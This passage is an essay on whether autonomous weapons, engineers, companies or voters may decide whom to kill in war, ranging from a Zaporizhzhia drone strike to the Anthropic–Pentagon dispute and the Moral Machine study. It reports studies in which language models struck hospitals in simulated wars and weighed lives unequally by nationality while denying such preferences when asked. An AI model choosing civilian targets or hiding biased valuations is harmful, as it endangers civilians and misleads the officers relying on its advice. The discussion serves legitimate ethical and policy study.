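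The second attack, on 6 July 2026, killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer's original report for The New York Times rests on more evidence. Ukrainian investigators found that the drones carried cameras but no antennas, and that about six had flown together without sending any radio signals. The fatal drone's minicomputer was not encrypted, so experts could read code showing which kinds of object it had been trained to attack. Times reporters photographed the same type of computer in two other drones, and its maker, Nvidia, confirmed the identification. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the report, points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The evidence about that drone comes from Ukrainian officials, who have a stake in the story, though their findings are detailed and consistent with the other wrecks.

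According to those findings, operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and left it to pick its exact target there, most likely propane tanks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But they had also chosen the place, and a petrol station in a city is normally a civilian object with people around it. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at objects such as pumps and propane tanks, and at military recruitment centres.

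The drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station and exploded, killing three people. The software does not seem to have mistaken anyone for a propane tank, so a higher confidence threshold would probably not have saved them. They would probably have lived if the operators had not sent the drone to a petrol station. A rule for turning away when people were near might also have helped, but someone would have had to want the drone to have that rule.

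Castellanos-Jankiewicz observes that once jamming cuts a drone off from its operator, liability can depend only on what people fed into it before launch. That may be hard to establish, because drones without a data link leave few operator logs or video recordings. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could read the list of targets because nobody had encrypted it.

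## Could a machine have the standing to decide

If better judgement can entitle a person to direct others, it might entitle a machine to do so too. On Raz's account of authority, an officer should obey an adviser if she would act better by obeying than by relying on her own judgement. If she could achieve as much militarily and kill fewer civilians by following a program's verdicts, she would seem to have the same reason to obey the program as to obey a better-informed colleague.

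### The case from competence

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare autonomous weapons with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and does what he intends. Real people do none of this reliably, least of all in combat. They are overconfident, they favour evidence for what they already believe, and fear and anger distort their decisions. Heller thinks autonomous weapons will eventually follow the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do. He says a state that had such weapons would then have to use them, because Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians. Even Christof Heyns, a former UN rapporteur on unlawful killings and a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, wrote that there could be such an obligation.

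Raz's account applies most easily to software that recommends targets, because an officer can choose whether to follow the recommendation. When a weapon fires by itself, nobody is following a recommendation at that moment. At most, the commander who launched it agreed beforehand to accept whatever targets it selected.

Even if a program judges better than an officer, that might not mean she should simply obey it. Parry and Viehoff hold that she should obey only if doing so works better than every other method open to her, and one alternative is to strike only when she and the program agree that the target is a fighter. Suppose they assess the same 1,000 civilians, and she mistakes 100 for fighters while the program mistakes 50. If their mistakes are independent, both would be wrong about only 5. Requiring agreement would also let more real fighters escape, so obedience might still be better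 in some battles, but the program's lower error rate does not establish that.

The evidence that machines already see better than soldiers is weak. Heller cites a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothing, with 94.78 per cent accuracy, about as well as people do. He mentions it because identifying a lawful target often means recognising a uniform. Image recognition has improved since, but a shop's photograph of a jacket is much easier to classify than a man in a muddy coat seen through smoke. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, a reply to Heller, Schwarz and Renic (2025) object that developers often build and test military systems on small, synthetic or unsuitable datasets. They want both critics and advocates to judge these weapons by what they do now rather than what they might one day do.

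### Language models in a simulated war

Weighing lives takes more than recognising uniforms. Armed forces have begun to try large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for planning. An American programme called Thunderforge is meant to draft plans and orders and test them in simulated wars. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how three general-purpose models choose targets.

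Each simulation had six fictional countries in an air conflict, all run by the same model. On each of 14 turns, every country could take three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the possible strikes were on military targets, such as an airbase. Five were on dual-use targets, such as a bridge or a power station, which serve both civilians and armed forces. The other five were on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran each model 30 times, ten in each of three regions.

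He also gave every civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, the average from three real attacks on similar places. A bridge counted as 5 deaths and a hospital as 210. The last two columns of the table show the average expected deaths for the civilian and dual-use strikes each model chose.

| Model | Runs with any strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per run | Dual-use targets struck per run | Expected deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | Expected deaths per strike, turns 10–14 |
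|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

A run allowed up to 252 actions, so a model choosing at random would have struck about 42 civilian targets. All three models struck far fewer, but the lawful number is zero. Bombing a hospital that has no military use is not a hard case of proportionality. The rise in expected deaths over a run also matters to anyone who wants to rely on such a model, because a test with a single isolated question would miss it.

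Drinkall warns that the set-up may have encouraged aggression, since half of the available actions were strikes. Among the differences between models in the number of civilian targets struck, only the gap between Llama and Gemini was statistically clear. The models were also old by late 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to what current ones would do. But Drinkall's conclusion about procurement does not depend on the exact figures. If models differ in how readily they strike civilian targets, an army that chooses a model is also choosing how much risk to civilians to accept.

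### Lives at different rates

A model could avoid hospitals and still value some people's lives more than others'. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested for this by making models choose between pairs of outcomes. They asked each question repeatedly and swapped the order of the options, so that a model with no preference would pick each about half the time. From the answers they calculated a score for every outcome, then compared the scores for different numbers of lives from different countries. By these scores, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also ranked Chinese lives above American ones, and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones.

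The calculation behind these rates affects how much to read into them. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the scores for each country to a curve of the form

U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives. On such a curve, going from 100 lives to 1,000 adds no more to the score than going from 1 to 10. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. Suppose a tenfold increase in lives adds 2 points to the score. A preference for one nationality worth 2 points then gives a rate of ten to one. If the model cares less about numbers, so that a tenfold increase adds only half a point, a preference worth half a point gives the same rate. A rate of ten to one may therefore reflect a strong preference between nationalities or a weak interest in how many people are involved. Neither would be a good quality in a targeting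 adviser.

It is less clear whether a model would apply these rates when recommending strikes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, the largest models gave their own highest-scoring answer somewhat over 60 per cent of the time. The scores therefore seem to have some connection with what models do, but they leave many answers unexplained.

A bias of this kind would be hard for an officer to notice. Asking GPT-4o directly whether it prefers one country's people may produce a denial, and the pattern appears only across many comparisons. On Raz's account, people may disregard an authority when it makes a clear mistake, but no single recommendation here would look clearly mistaken.

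People are biased too, and neither study compared the models with human officers. A program that achieves the same military results as officers and kills fewer civilians has done better, however anyone weighs a civilian's life against a bridge. But when a greater military advantage would mean more civilian deaths, there is no agreed answer to judge the program against. Matching the median answer of the officers in Statman and colleagues' experiment would not show that a program judges better than the officers who disagreed with it. The competence argument therefore supports having a machine identify targets much more strongly than it supports having one decide how many lives a target is worth.

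### Judging without rules or reasons

Some philosophers think that no amount of accuracy would be enough. In a 2015 article that Heller cites, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Jay Strawser gave two reasons. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules. However long the list, a case will come up in which a thoughtful person would see that following it would be wrong.

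This is a serious problem for a design like Arkin's governor, which checked proposed attacks against written prohibitions. It is less clearly a problem for a language model, which learns from examples and can respond to situations that no programmer listed. But a language model gives up the main attraction of written rules, which is that people can read them. Officers could inspect the line in Arkin's table that allowed low damage for a convoy, but researchers found GPT-4o's exchange rate between nationalities only because they went looking for it.

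Second, machines cannot act for the right reasons. A soldier who shoots a lawful target because he hates the man's religion has done something wrong, even if a better soldier would also have fired. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, trace this concern with soldiers' motives back to Augustine. They say an agent needs something like beliefs and desires to act for a reason, and that these probably require consciousness. A machine without them cannot act for any reason, including the right ones.

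Purves, Jenkins and Strawser objected that machines cannot act for the right reasons, but they acknowledged that machines cannot act for the wrong reasons either. If most soldiers kill out of hatred or revenge, replacing them with machines would remove a wrong from war. They also accepted that good results could outweigh their objection. They wrote that if autonomous weapons would cut civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000, that might well matter more than the machines' lack of reasons.

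### Respect for the person killed

Other critics think that killing by machine wrongs the person killed. Heyns thought the decision to kill was so grave that a human should make it afresh each time. Otherwise, he argued, an army treats its victim as an object rather than a person. The philosopher Robert Sparrow bases a similar objection on responsibility. According to Skerker and colleagues, he argued in 2007 that a war is permissible only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths of enemy soldiers. If a weapon chooses for itself, he thought, it would be unfair to blame its programmer or its commander, and it makes no sense to blame the weapon. He concluded that nobody could then be held responsible, and that the army would have treated its enemies like vermin.

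Sparrow later put the point in terms of relationships. He argued that even in war an attacker must relate to the enemy as one person to another and recognise what makes him a legitimate target. He said an autonomous weapon cannot do this, and that it comes between its victim and the officer who launched it. But he admitted that the weapon may be only a tool the officer uses to kill someone whose identity she does not know. In that case the required relationship could exist between the officer and the victim.

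Heller replies that much of the killing in modern war is at least as impersonal. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet do not see the people below as individuals. Most American drone strikes, he says, have been aimed at unidentified men whose behaviour fitted a pattern. A person about to die from a missile usually cannot tell whether a human or a program selected him, and might even prefer the program if it is less likely to hit him by mistake or if it kills him cleanly.

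That last point concerns more people than the one who dies. Suppose soldiers clearing a town would kill 20 civilians by mistake and machines would kill 5. If an army sent the soldiers out of respect for the people it might kill, it would have to explain to the families of the 15 additional dead why this form of respect was worth their relatives' lives. A human decision to kill can be disrespectful too. The German court that struck down the Aviation Security Act also spoke of treating people as objects, and it was objecting to an order that a human minister would have given.

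Peter Asaro's version of the objection is closer to the question of standing. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) quotes him as saying, "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes." He thinks human judgement is part of what makes a system just. Many people would object to a program that convicted defendants, even if its verdicts matched those of the best judges. But a defendant can answer the case against him in court. A soldier in a trench gets no hearing from the artillery officer who shells him, so he loses less when a program replaces the officer than a defendant would if a program replaced the judge.

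### What soldiers might have agreed to

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins think these objections come close to a real wrong without identifying it. They start from the traditional view that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to attack each other. They argue that people who join an army give up their right not to be targeted, but only in relation to enemies who can reason morally and understand the value of a life. A robot understands neither its own mortality nor anyone else's, so it cannot have the permission an enemy soldier has, and the soldier's commander cannot pass that permission on to it. The wrong, on their account, is that an army that sends robots to kill soldiers breaks the terms on which those soldiers agreed to fight.

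They offer this mainly to explain why so many people find such weapons repugnant, and they do not claim that it outweighs every benefit. Philosophers who deny that enlisting gives anyone permission to kill a soldier, as Parry does with his example of the bodyguard, will reject the starting point. The account also applies only to combatants, because civilians have not given up their right not to be killed, whether by a human or a machine.

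Another difficulty is that the argument needs a robot somewhere between a tool and a person, independent enough to be the one doing the killing but unable to understand what killing is. If the robot is only a tool, the commander is using his own permission through it, as he does when he fires a shell, and does not need to pass the permission on. If it is a full moral agent, it could hold the permission itself. The intermediate description may fit some future weapons, but it does not seem to fit a drone that compares shapes with a list.

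### Lawful targets who are spared

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell could have shot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. The law would have allowed it, but Orwell did not fire, partly because the man seemed to him a fellow creature and not a fascist. Shany and Shereshevsky use the story to make an objection that holds even if machines follow the law perfectly. The law of armed conflict permits soldiers to kill lawful targets but never requires it, so much depends on when soldiers choose to hold back. A weapon programmed to attack every lawful target would use all the force the law allows.

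The usual measures of a weapon's performance would not capture this loss. Suppose soldiers encounter 100 enemy fighters, spare 10 of them, and kill 12 civilians by mistake. Machines in the same battle kill all 100 fighters and 5 civilians. The machines kill more people in total, 105 compared with 102, but they have the better legal record because the rule of proportionality does not count enemy fighters' deaths as harm.

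Heller answers arguments from compassion by pointing out that soldiers also feel anger and fear, which lead to far more killing than pity prevents. Shany and Shereshevsky avoid this reply by basing their argument on the soldier's ability to choose, whatever the motive. They think it matters to human dignity that the person holding the weapon might decide not to fire, even on a whim, and that the person facing it can hope for that. This is plausible when two soldiers can see each other, but less so when one is asleep in a barracks and a missile is already on its way.

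They add that machines that performed much better than people might still be justified, and that the objection would weaken if engineers could build machines that sometimes hold back as people do. Engineers could certainly program some restraint, such as a rule against firing at anyone who is unarmed and running away. A commander could also decide before launch to spare certain lawful targets. Both measures would save lives, but neither would have saved the man with the trousers unless someone had anticipated a case like his.

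### "Who went to war here?"

Most of this debate concerns strikes in a war that people have already started. In *The Automation of Authority*, Phillips (2021) asks whether a machine could start one. In his example, a state at peace sets up a system that watches armed groups abroad. The system detects a real and imminent threat that diplomacy cannot stop. It sends its own weapons, which kill or capture the right people and harm as few others as possible. The government finds out too late to intervene.

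If a state's automated system starts a war, Phillips asks, "Who went to war here?" On the traditional view only a legitimate authority, usually a state, may begin a war, and this state did not decide to. Phillips doubts that the keenest advocates of such systems can reply that the state decided when it set up the system, because they do not want the machines to carry out any nation's political will. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, for example, would have them enforce the law impartially. An advocate could instead drop the requirement of authority, as Fabre would, and ask only whether the war was just. Phillips sees some appeal in this, because he finds it hard to imagine that a competent machine with no human influence would have started the Iraq War.

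But he also points to the vetoes that Benbaji gives to the public and to a war's intended beneficiaries. Neither group can veto a war that is over before it hears of it. The public could vote on the system in advance, but it would be approving a class of wars without knowing the facts of any of them. The vote would also leave out what the beneficiaries of a particular war know about its value to them. Phillips's objection is narrow, since it does not apply to a weapon that selects targets after a government has gone to war. Where it does apply, it seems sound, and making the system more accurate would not answer it.

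### Mines and obedient soldiers

Heller's general reply to objections based on what machines lack is that they would condemn too much. If it is wrong to kill without choosing the particular victim, then many older weapons and tactics were wrong too. Since the 1960s, navies have used the Mark 46 torpedo, which searches for any submarine within range. In the Cold War, the American CAPTOR mine detected Soviet submarines by sound and fired at them automatically. Soldiers have long fired barrages into an area without knowing who was there.

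His reply works better against some of the objections than others. It also helps to ask what each objection would imply about a soldier who simply follows orders.

| Objection | Does it also count against mines? | Does it also count against an obedient soldier? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement cannot be written as rules | Yes: a mine follows one very crude rule | Only if he follows orders even when he can see that they do not fit the case |
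| A machine cannot act for the right reasons | Yes, if the mine and not the person who laid it is taken to do the killing | Yes, if he kills only from fear of punishment |
| Being killed by a machine denies respect | Yes, and against much bombing from the air | Not if he recognises his target as a person |
| Soldiers give up their rights only to moral agents | Only if the mine and not the person who laid it is taken to do the killing | No: he is still a moral agent |
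| A machine cannot choose to spare a lawful target | Yes | Only if he would never hold fire |
| A machine lacks authority to begin a war | Not if people laid the mine during a war | Not if his government has already gone to war |

A critic can consistently accept that mines are wrong, and that conclusion is not absurd. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines, though mainly because they keep killing civilians long after a war. The critic may also have to reject torpedoes and long-range artillery, which few governments would give up.

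Schwarz and Renic deny that the older weapons are comparable. They say that AI weapons will look for targets using much broader criteria than a torpedo does and will act more independently. They add that even a soldier who fires blindly into a wood understands what it is to kill someone. This is a good answer about the soldier but a weaker one about mines, because no operator is present when a mine goes off. Only the person who laid the mine could have that understanding, and an officer who launches an autonomous weapon can understand killing just as well.

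### Does the machine decide anything?

Heller also denies that autonomous weapons decide whom to kill. If a weapon fires whenever the probability that a camera image matches a stored one is above 95 per cent, it is carrying out a decision people made when they set the rule. On this view, asking whether the weapon has standing makes no more sense than asking whether a rifle does.

Schwarz and Renic agree that machines do not make decisions as people do. They object that a machine now fills a role that used to require human judgement. Heller himself says that nobody can know in advance every target an autonomous weapon will attack. Schwarz and Renic doubt that writing a general rule involves as much judgement as deciding to kill a particular person.

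Heller's view, if correct, also undermines the competence argument for giving machines authority. A tool's accuracy is a reason to use it, not to obey it. The question would then be whether the people who set its rules and sent it out had the standing to decide. Heller can accept this, since he defends the use of the weapons, not their right to command anyone.

His description fits a weapon whose makers wrote its rules much better than it fits a language model. Mazeika and colleagues present the values they found as products of training, probably shaped by the text that models learn from, and nothing in their results suggests that anyone at OpenAI chose to value one Japanese life as highly as ten American ones. If an army acted on such a model's advice, no person would have chosen that weighting, and on Heller's view no machine would have either. The army could still be to blame for using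 a model it had not checked, but it could not defend the weighting by appealing to the standing of whoever chose it, because nobody did.

### What delegation might change

Treating the machine as the decision-maker creates a different problem. In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert (2023) raises the possibility that harmful acts that are ordinarily impermissible could become permissible when handed to AI. Machines have neither rights nor duties, and most accounts of wrongful killing assume that the killer had a duty not to kill. A boulder that rolls down a hill and crushes a man has not violated his rights. If an autonomous weapon really acted independently of everyone who built and launched it, it might not violate its victims' rights either. It could then be permissible for an army to use machines to kill people whom its soldiers would have no right to kill.

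That conclusion is hard to accept, and the natural way to avoid it is to hold the people who launch the weapon to the duties they would have if they did the shooting themselves. They may deserve less leeway. We may excuse a terrified soldier who shoots at a movement in the dark and kills a child, but an engineer who deliberately programmed a weapon to fire at unidentified movements, in the safety of an office, would not have the excuse of fear.

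Eggert also asks how to weigh a reduction in harm against the value of putting wrongs right afterwards. Suppose soldiers would kill 100 civilians in a campaign, and investigators could establish who was at fault for each death. Machines would kill 60, and nobody would be at fault for any of them. Choosing the soldiers would mean accepting 40 more deaths so that someone could be blamed. That seems unjustified, particularly as a state could compensate the families whether or not anyone was at fault.

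## Could designers, companies or the public decide in advance

If a machine cannot have the standing to weigh lives, the people who decide before launch how it will weigh them might have that standing. Engineers already make some of these decisions when they build the software. The companies that sell it can attach conditions to its use, and some researchers have proposed asking the public.

### Engineers and legislators

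An engineer who sets a weapon's confidence threshold is doing something much like legislating, because she writes a general rule in advance that software then applies to strangers. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) argues that software cannot recognise moral principles, so an autonomous weapon can only follow the judgements of a few people, mainly its programmers and the commanders who deploy it. Those judgements have to be expressed as physical features that the weapon can detect. One of his examples is a rule to shoot only at armed, two-legged figures in light blue uniforms who are not close to anyone else. Whoever writes that rule also decides whether the weapon will shoot a farmer in a light blue jacket who is carrying a shotgun.

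Unlike engineers, legislators are elected, can be voted out, and publish what they decide. A court can strike down a statute before anyone uses it, as Germany's constitutional court did with the law on hijacked planes. Police officers, prosecutors and judges also apply the statute to each case, and any of them may see that it does not fit. Software applies its rule without these people, and the threshold is often a commercial or military secret.

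If an engineer proposes a rule and the army adopts it, the decision seems to be the army's, as long as it understands what it is adopting. Similarly, unelected civil servants draft laws, but the legislature decides whether to pass them. If the specification allows at most one mistaken strike in ten and the engineer meets it, the army made the choice. But if the specification requires only "reliable" identification, and the engineer settles on a threshold of 0.75 because it does well in trials, nobody else has considered what that number implies about civilians' lives.

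An engineer's weights can therefore have the state's authority if an official with the power to change them has seen and approved them. But they can't have more authority than the state does, and the state's authority over foreign bystanders is doubtful.

### Engineers and soldiers under orders

An engineer might say that she is more like a soldier carrying out orders than a legislator. Her specification comes from an office that answers to a minister, and the officers who wrote it know more about war than she does. On Raz's account of authority, that could be a good reason to follow it.

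But an order to attack a particular bridge leaves a soldier much less to decide than a specification leaves an engineer. If she is instructed to avoid civilian vehicles, it is still her job to decide how to classify a pickup truck with a soldier in the back. The soldier may also be able to see that the situation has changed, like the tank driver who finds civilians under the bridge, but the engineer will not be there when the weapon is used. Her position is easier in other ways, because she is not under fire, has months to ask questions, and can usually resign without facing a court martial.

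Miller says that a superior's orders do not necessarily remove even a soldier's responsibility, and that an operator ought not to pull the trigger if doing so would be unlawful. The same reasoning suggests that an engineer should refuse a specification if she can see that it will make a weapon fire on ambulances. Miller writes mainly about the use of autonomous weapons, not their design, but he does say that designers and manufacturers who know a weapon will behave unpredictably share responsibility for the harm with the commanders who deploy it.

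### When many people contribute

Dozens of people may contribute to one automated strike, and each can say that their part was small. Miller argues that responsibility can be joint. People act jointly when each intentionally does a part to bring about a shared end, and each has that end only because the others have it too.

Miller's example is a drone strike. A soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts confirm it from the drone's pictures, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Miller holds all of them jointly responsible for the killing, even if the army's rules make only the commander answerable for it. If there were 30 of them, each would be responsible for the death together with the others, rather than for a thirtieth of it. Punishment for a wrongful killing could still vary with what each person did, and Miller would normally punish commanders more heavily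 than subordinates.

An engineer who builds targeting software for an army fits this account fairly well, because she wants the weapon to hit the army's targets and knows that others will do the rest. The account is harder to apply to a worker who sorts pictures of tractors for a few pence each without knowing what they are for. Nvidia made the minicomputer in the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, but that alone does not mean it shared the Russian operators' goal. Such people may still have been careless, even if they did not share the goal of those who used the weapon.

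Miller thinks institutions can close some of these gaps by creating roles with new duties. For example, an army could require a named engineer and a named officer to sign for every confidence threshold. He would also consider making a whole unit criminally liable for a very bad outcome, including members who failed to stop or report what the others were doing.

Sharing responsibility for a decision does not give designers the right to make it. The driver of a getaway car shares responsibility for the robbery but had no right to take part in it. If an engineer shares responsibility for wrongful deaths, she should have taken more care or refused the work.

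### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic's refusal to drop its conditions on the use of its model Claude led to a public fight with the US government. The company had supplied Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened next, largely from facts that neither side disputes.

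In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

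Anthropic did not agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. It also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

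Hegseth saw the limits as an attempt to "seize veto power" over the armed forces' operations. He said that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", should decide what those forces do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, objected to terms that constrained the department more than the law does, and warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, supported the government in court. It argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that can withhold critical technology or set conditions on it creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

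The government had relied on two different procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the court in California ruled largely in its favour. The judge held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond first and had misused the law on supply chain risks. The ruling barred the administration from enforcing its measures against the company, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. Neither side disputed that, once the Pentagon had deployed a model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asked the model.

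On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the opposite result under the other law. The majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that she read the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product or extract data. She thought the law's history concerned hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

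Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had still not decided by 20 November, and Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. According to Constantin, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the Pentagon had shifted about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

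The courts were deciding what the government may do to a supplier it distrusts. Neither court had to decide whether fully autonomous weapons are acceptable, and the California judge noted that nobody disputed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

### What a refusal decides

The government has a serious argument about democracy. Voters can remove a president who fights a war badly, but not Anthropic's chief executive. If the only companies able to build such models all imposed the same limit, they would in effect be setting national defence policy without a vote. The government also has to answer to the families of soldiers who might have lived if the army had had a better tool.

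The company's side has a different argument, which does not depend on having authority over anyone. Rachel needs some entitlement to use force on Vicky's behalf, but none to stay out of the fight. Similarly, a gunsmith who refuses to sell to the police has not decided whom they may shoot. Her refusal may still be wrong, for instance if a gunman is on the loose and no one else can supply the police, but it would be wrong because she failed to help, not because she made a decision that belonged to someone else.

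The consequences of withholding a program still matter. Suppose an army would kill 60 civilians in a campaign without the program and 40 with it. A company that withholds it has some reason to reconsider, because 20 more people will die. But the company has not chosen who they are, and if the program is less reliable than the people it replaces, withholding it would save lives. Anthropic said it feared serious mistakes. It presumably knows more than the Pentagon about how its models fail, so on Raz's account officers have a reason to listen to it about that, but no reason to defer to it about what a target is worth.

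A supplier can influence killing in several ways, and some come much closer than others to deciding who dies.

| What the company does | What it decides | Who decides which people to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to sell | Whether the army has this tool | The army, with other tools |
| Sells the tool but bans one kind of use | Which jobs the army can use the tool for | The army |
| Approves exceptions to the ban one at a time | Whether the tool can be used in a particular operation | The army, but the company can affect the result |
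| Trains a model that ranks targets | How the tool compares people and objects | Partly the company, perhaps without intending it |

The dispute was partly about approving individual exceptions. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. He described this as an "approval role" in operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions except through its usage policies. But if the company had granted exceptions by telephone, it would have been judging particular operations, probably with far less information than the commander. A fixed ban leaves those judgements to the military, although it sounds less accommodating.

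Hegseth's worry about a veto would also be reasonable if a supplier could switch off its software halfway through a battle. According to Constantin, a presidential memo in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on unless the government approved first. A government can prohibit this kind of interference after a sale without forcing any company to sell.

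A company that accepts all lawful uses of its model may end up with more influence over who dies than one that refuses. The law does not specify how many civilian deaths the destruction of a bridge can justify, so an army can use a model lawfully and still rely on how the model learned in training to weigh civilian lives against military targets. Hegseth's principle that elected leaders should decide counts against leaving that judgment to a company, just as it counts against a company's veto. The principle also does not account for the people under attack, who did not elect the president or choose Anthropic.

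### Forty million decisions about driverless cars

If neither engineers nor companies have a mandate, an alternative is to ask the public. The largest attempt to collect public views on whose lives to save concerned driverless cars. *The Moral Machine Experiment*, published in Nature in 2018 by Edmond Awad and colleagues, described a website that showed visitors a driverless car about to have an unavoidable accident. Visitors had to choose whether the car should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. For example, the car might either hit three pensioners crossing on a red light or hit a barrier and kill the young family inside.

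The researchers varied nine features, including how many people would die, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. They collected almost 40 million decisions in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories. Because the computer combined these features at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

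Visitors' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They also tended to favour people who had high status, were fit or obeyed the traffic signals.

These preferences varied in strength by region. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster, which included Japan, Taiwan and several mostly Muslim countries, than in a "Southern" one made up largely of Latin American countries. The preference for humans over pets was weakest in the Southern cluster. In countries with greater economic inequality, visitors treated rich and poor characters more unequally.

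The visitors were not a representative sample of any country. They had internet access and had chosen to play, and many were young, educated men. Even a perfectly representative sample would not settle whose preferences a Japanese car should follow in Brazil.

### Turning votes into a rule

A car will meet combinations of people that nobody has voted on, so a table of past answers is not enough. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the Moral Machine, proposed a solution in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018). They used about 18 million comparisons made by 1.3 million people on its website, and presented the result as a proof of concept.

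They first estimated a set of weights for each voter from that person's answers. An outcome is a list of features x, such as how many children and pensioners die, and the voter's weights β turn the list into a score, β·x. The model assumes that people answer with some randomness, so the probability that a voter prefers outcome x to outcome y is

Φ(β·(x − y)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 0.5 if the two outcomes have equal scores and approaches 1 as x's lead grows.

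The system then averages everyone's weights into one set for society. When the car faces a new dilemma, it uses those averages to score the outcomes and picks the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, for preferences described by a model of this kind, a large family of voting rules would all pick the same outcome, so the designers need not choose between them.

Averaging voters' weights can produce a decision that most of the voters would reject. Suppose a car must kill either one child or two pensioners. Two voters count every death as one unit of harm. A third counts a pensioner's death as one and a child's as five. The average for a child is (1 + 1 + 5)/3, or about 2.3, and for a pensioner it is 1. The car therefore kills the two pensioners, for a total of 2, although two of the three voters would have saved them. In the researchers' tests, the averages usually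 gave the same answer as a vote among the individual models, but this is not guaranteed. Voters who answer very consistently can also end up with large weights, which gives them more influence than voters who find the cases hard.

An army could build a similar system for strikes by asking citizens how many civilian deaths they would accept for various targets. Their answers would supply the kind of values that Arkin's team had to invent for its table, but the fact that citizens chose those values might not justify using them.

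### Preferences and permissions

A preference for saving one person over another does not by itself give anyone permission to act on it. If most people would rather save an executive than a homeless man, the homeless man still has the same claim to protection. The people in Parry's lift could not authorise the rescuer to kill a bystander, even if a million voters also wanted the bystander dead.

A defender of voting could answer that a society has to settle disagreements somehow, and that majority rule treats citizens as equals. That argument is stronger when the decision applies to all voters, such as how much to spend on crash barriers. But a vote to protect fit people first lets one group reduce its own risk by increasing another's.

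The Moral Machine may also have misrepresented what people want. In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray pointed out that visitors had to choose a victim and could not ask the car to ignore the differences between people. When Bigman and Gray offered that option, participants overwhelmingly wanted cars to treat people equally, whatever their sex, age or status.

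A forced choice can hide people's preference for ignoring age. Suppose 80 of 100 people want a car to ignore age, 16 want it to favour children and 4 want it to favour pensioners, but the website makes all of them choose between a child and a pensioner. If 60 of the 80 reluctantly pick the child and 20 pick the pensioner, the result is 76 to 24 for the child, which looks like a strong demand for discrimination by age.

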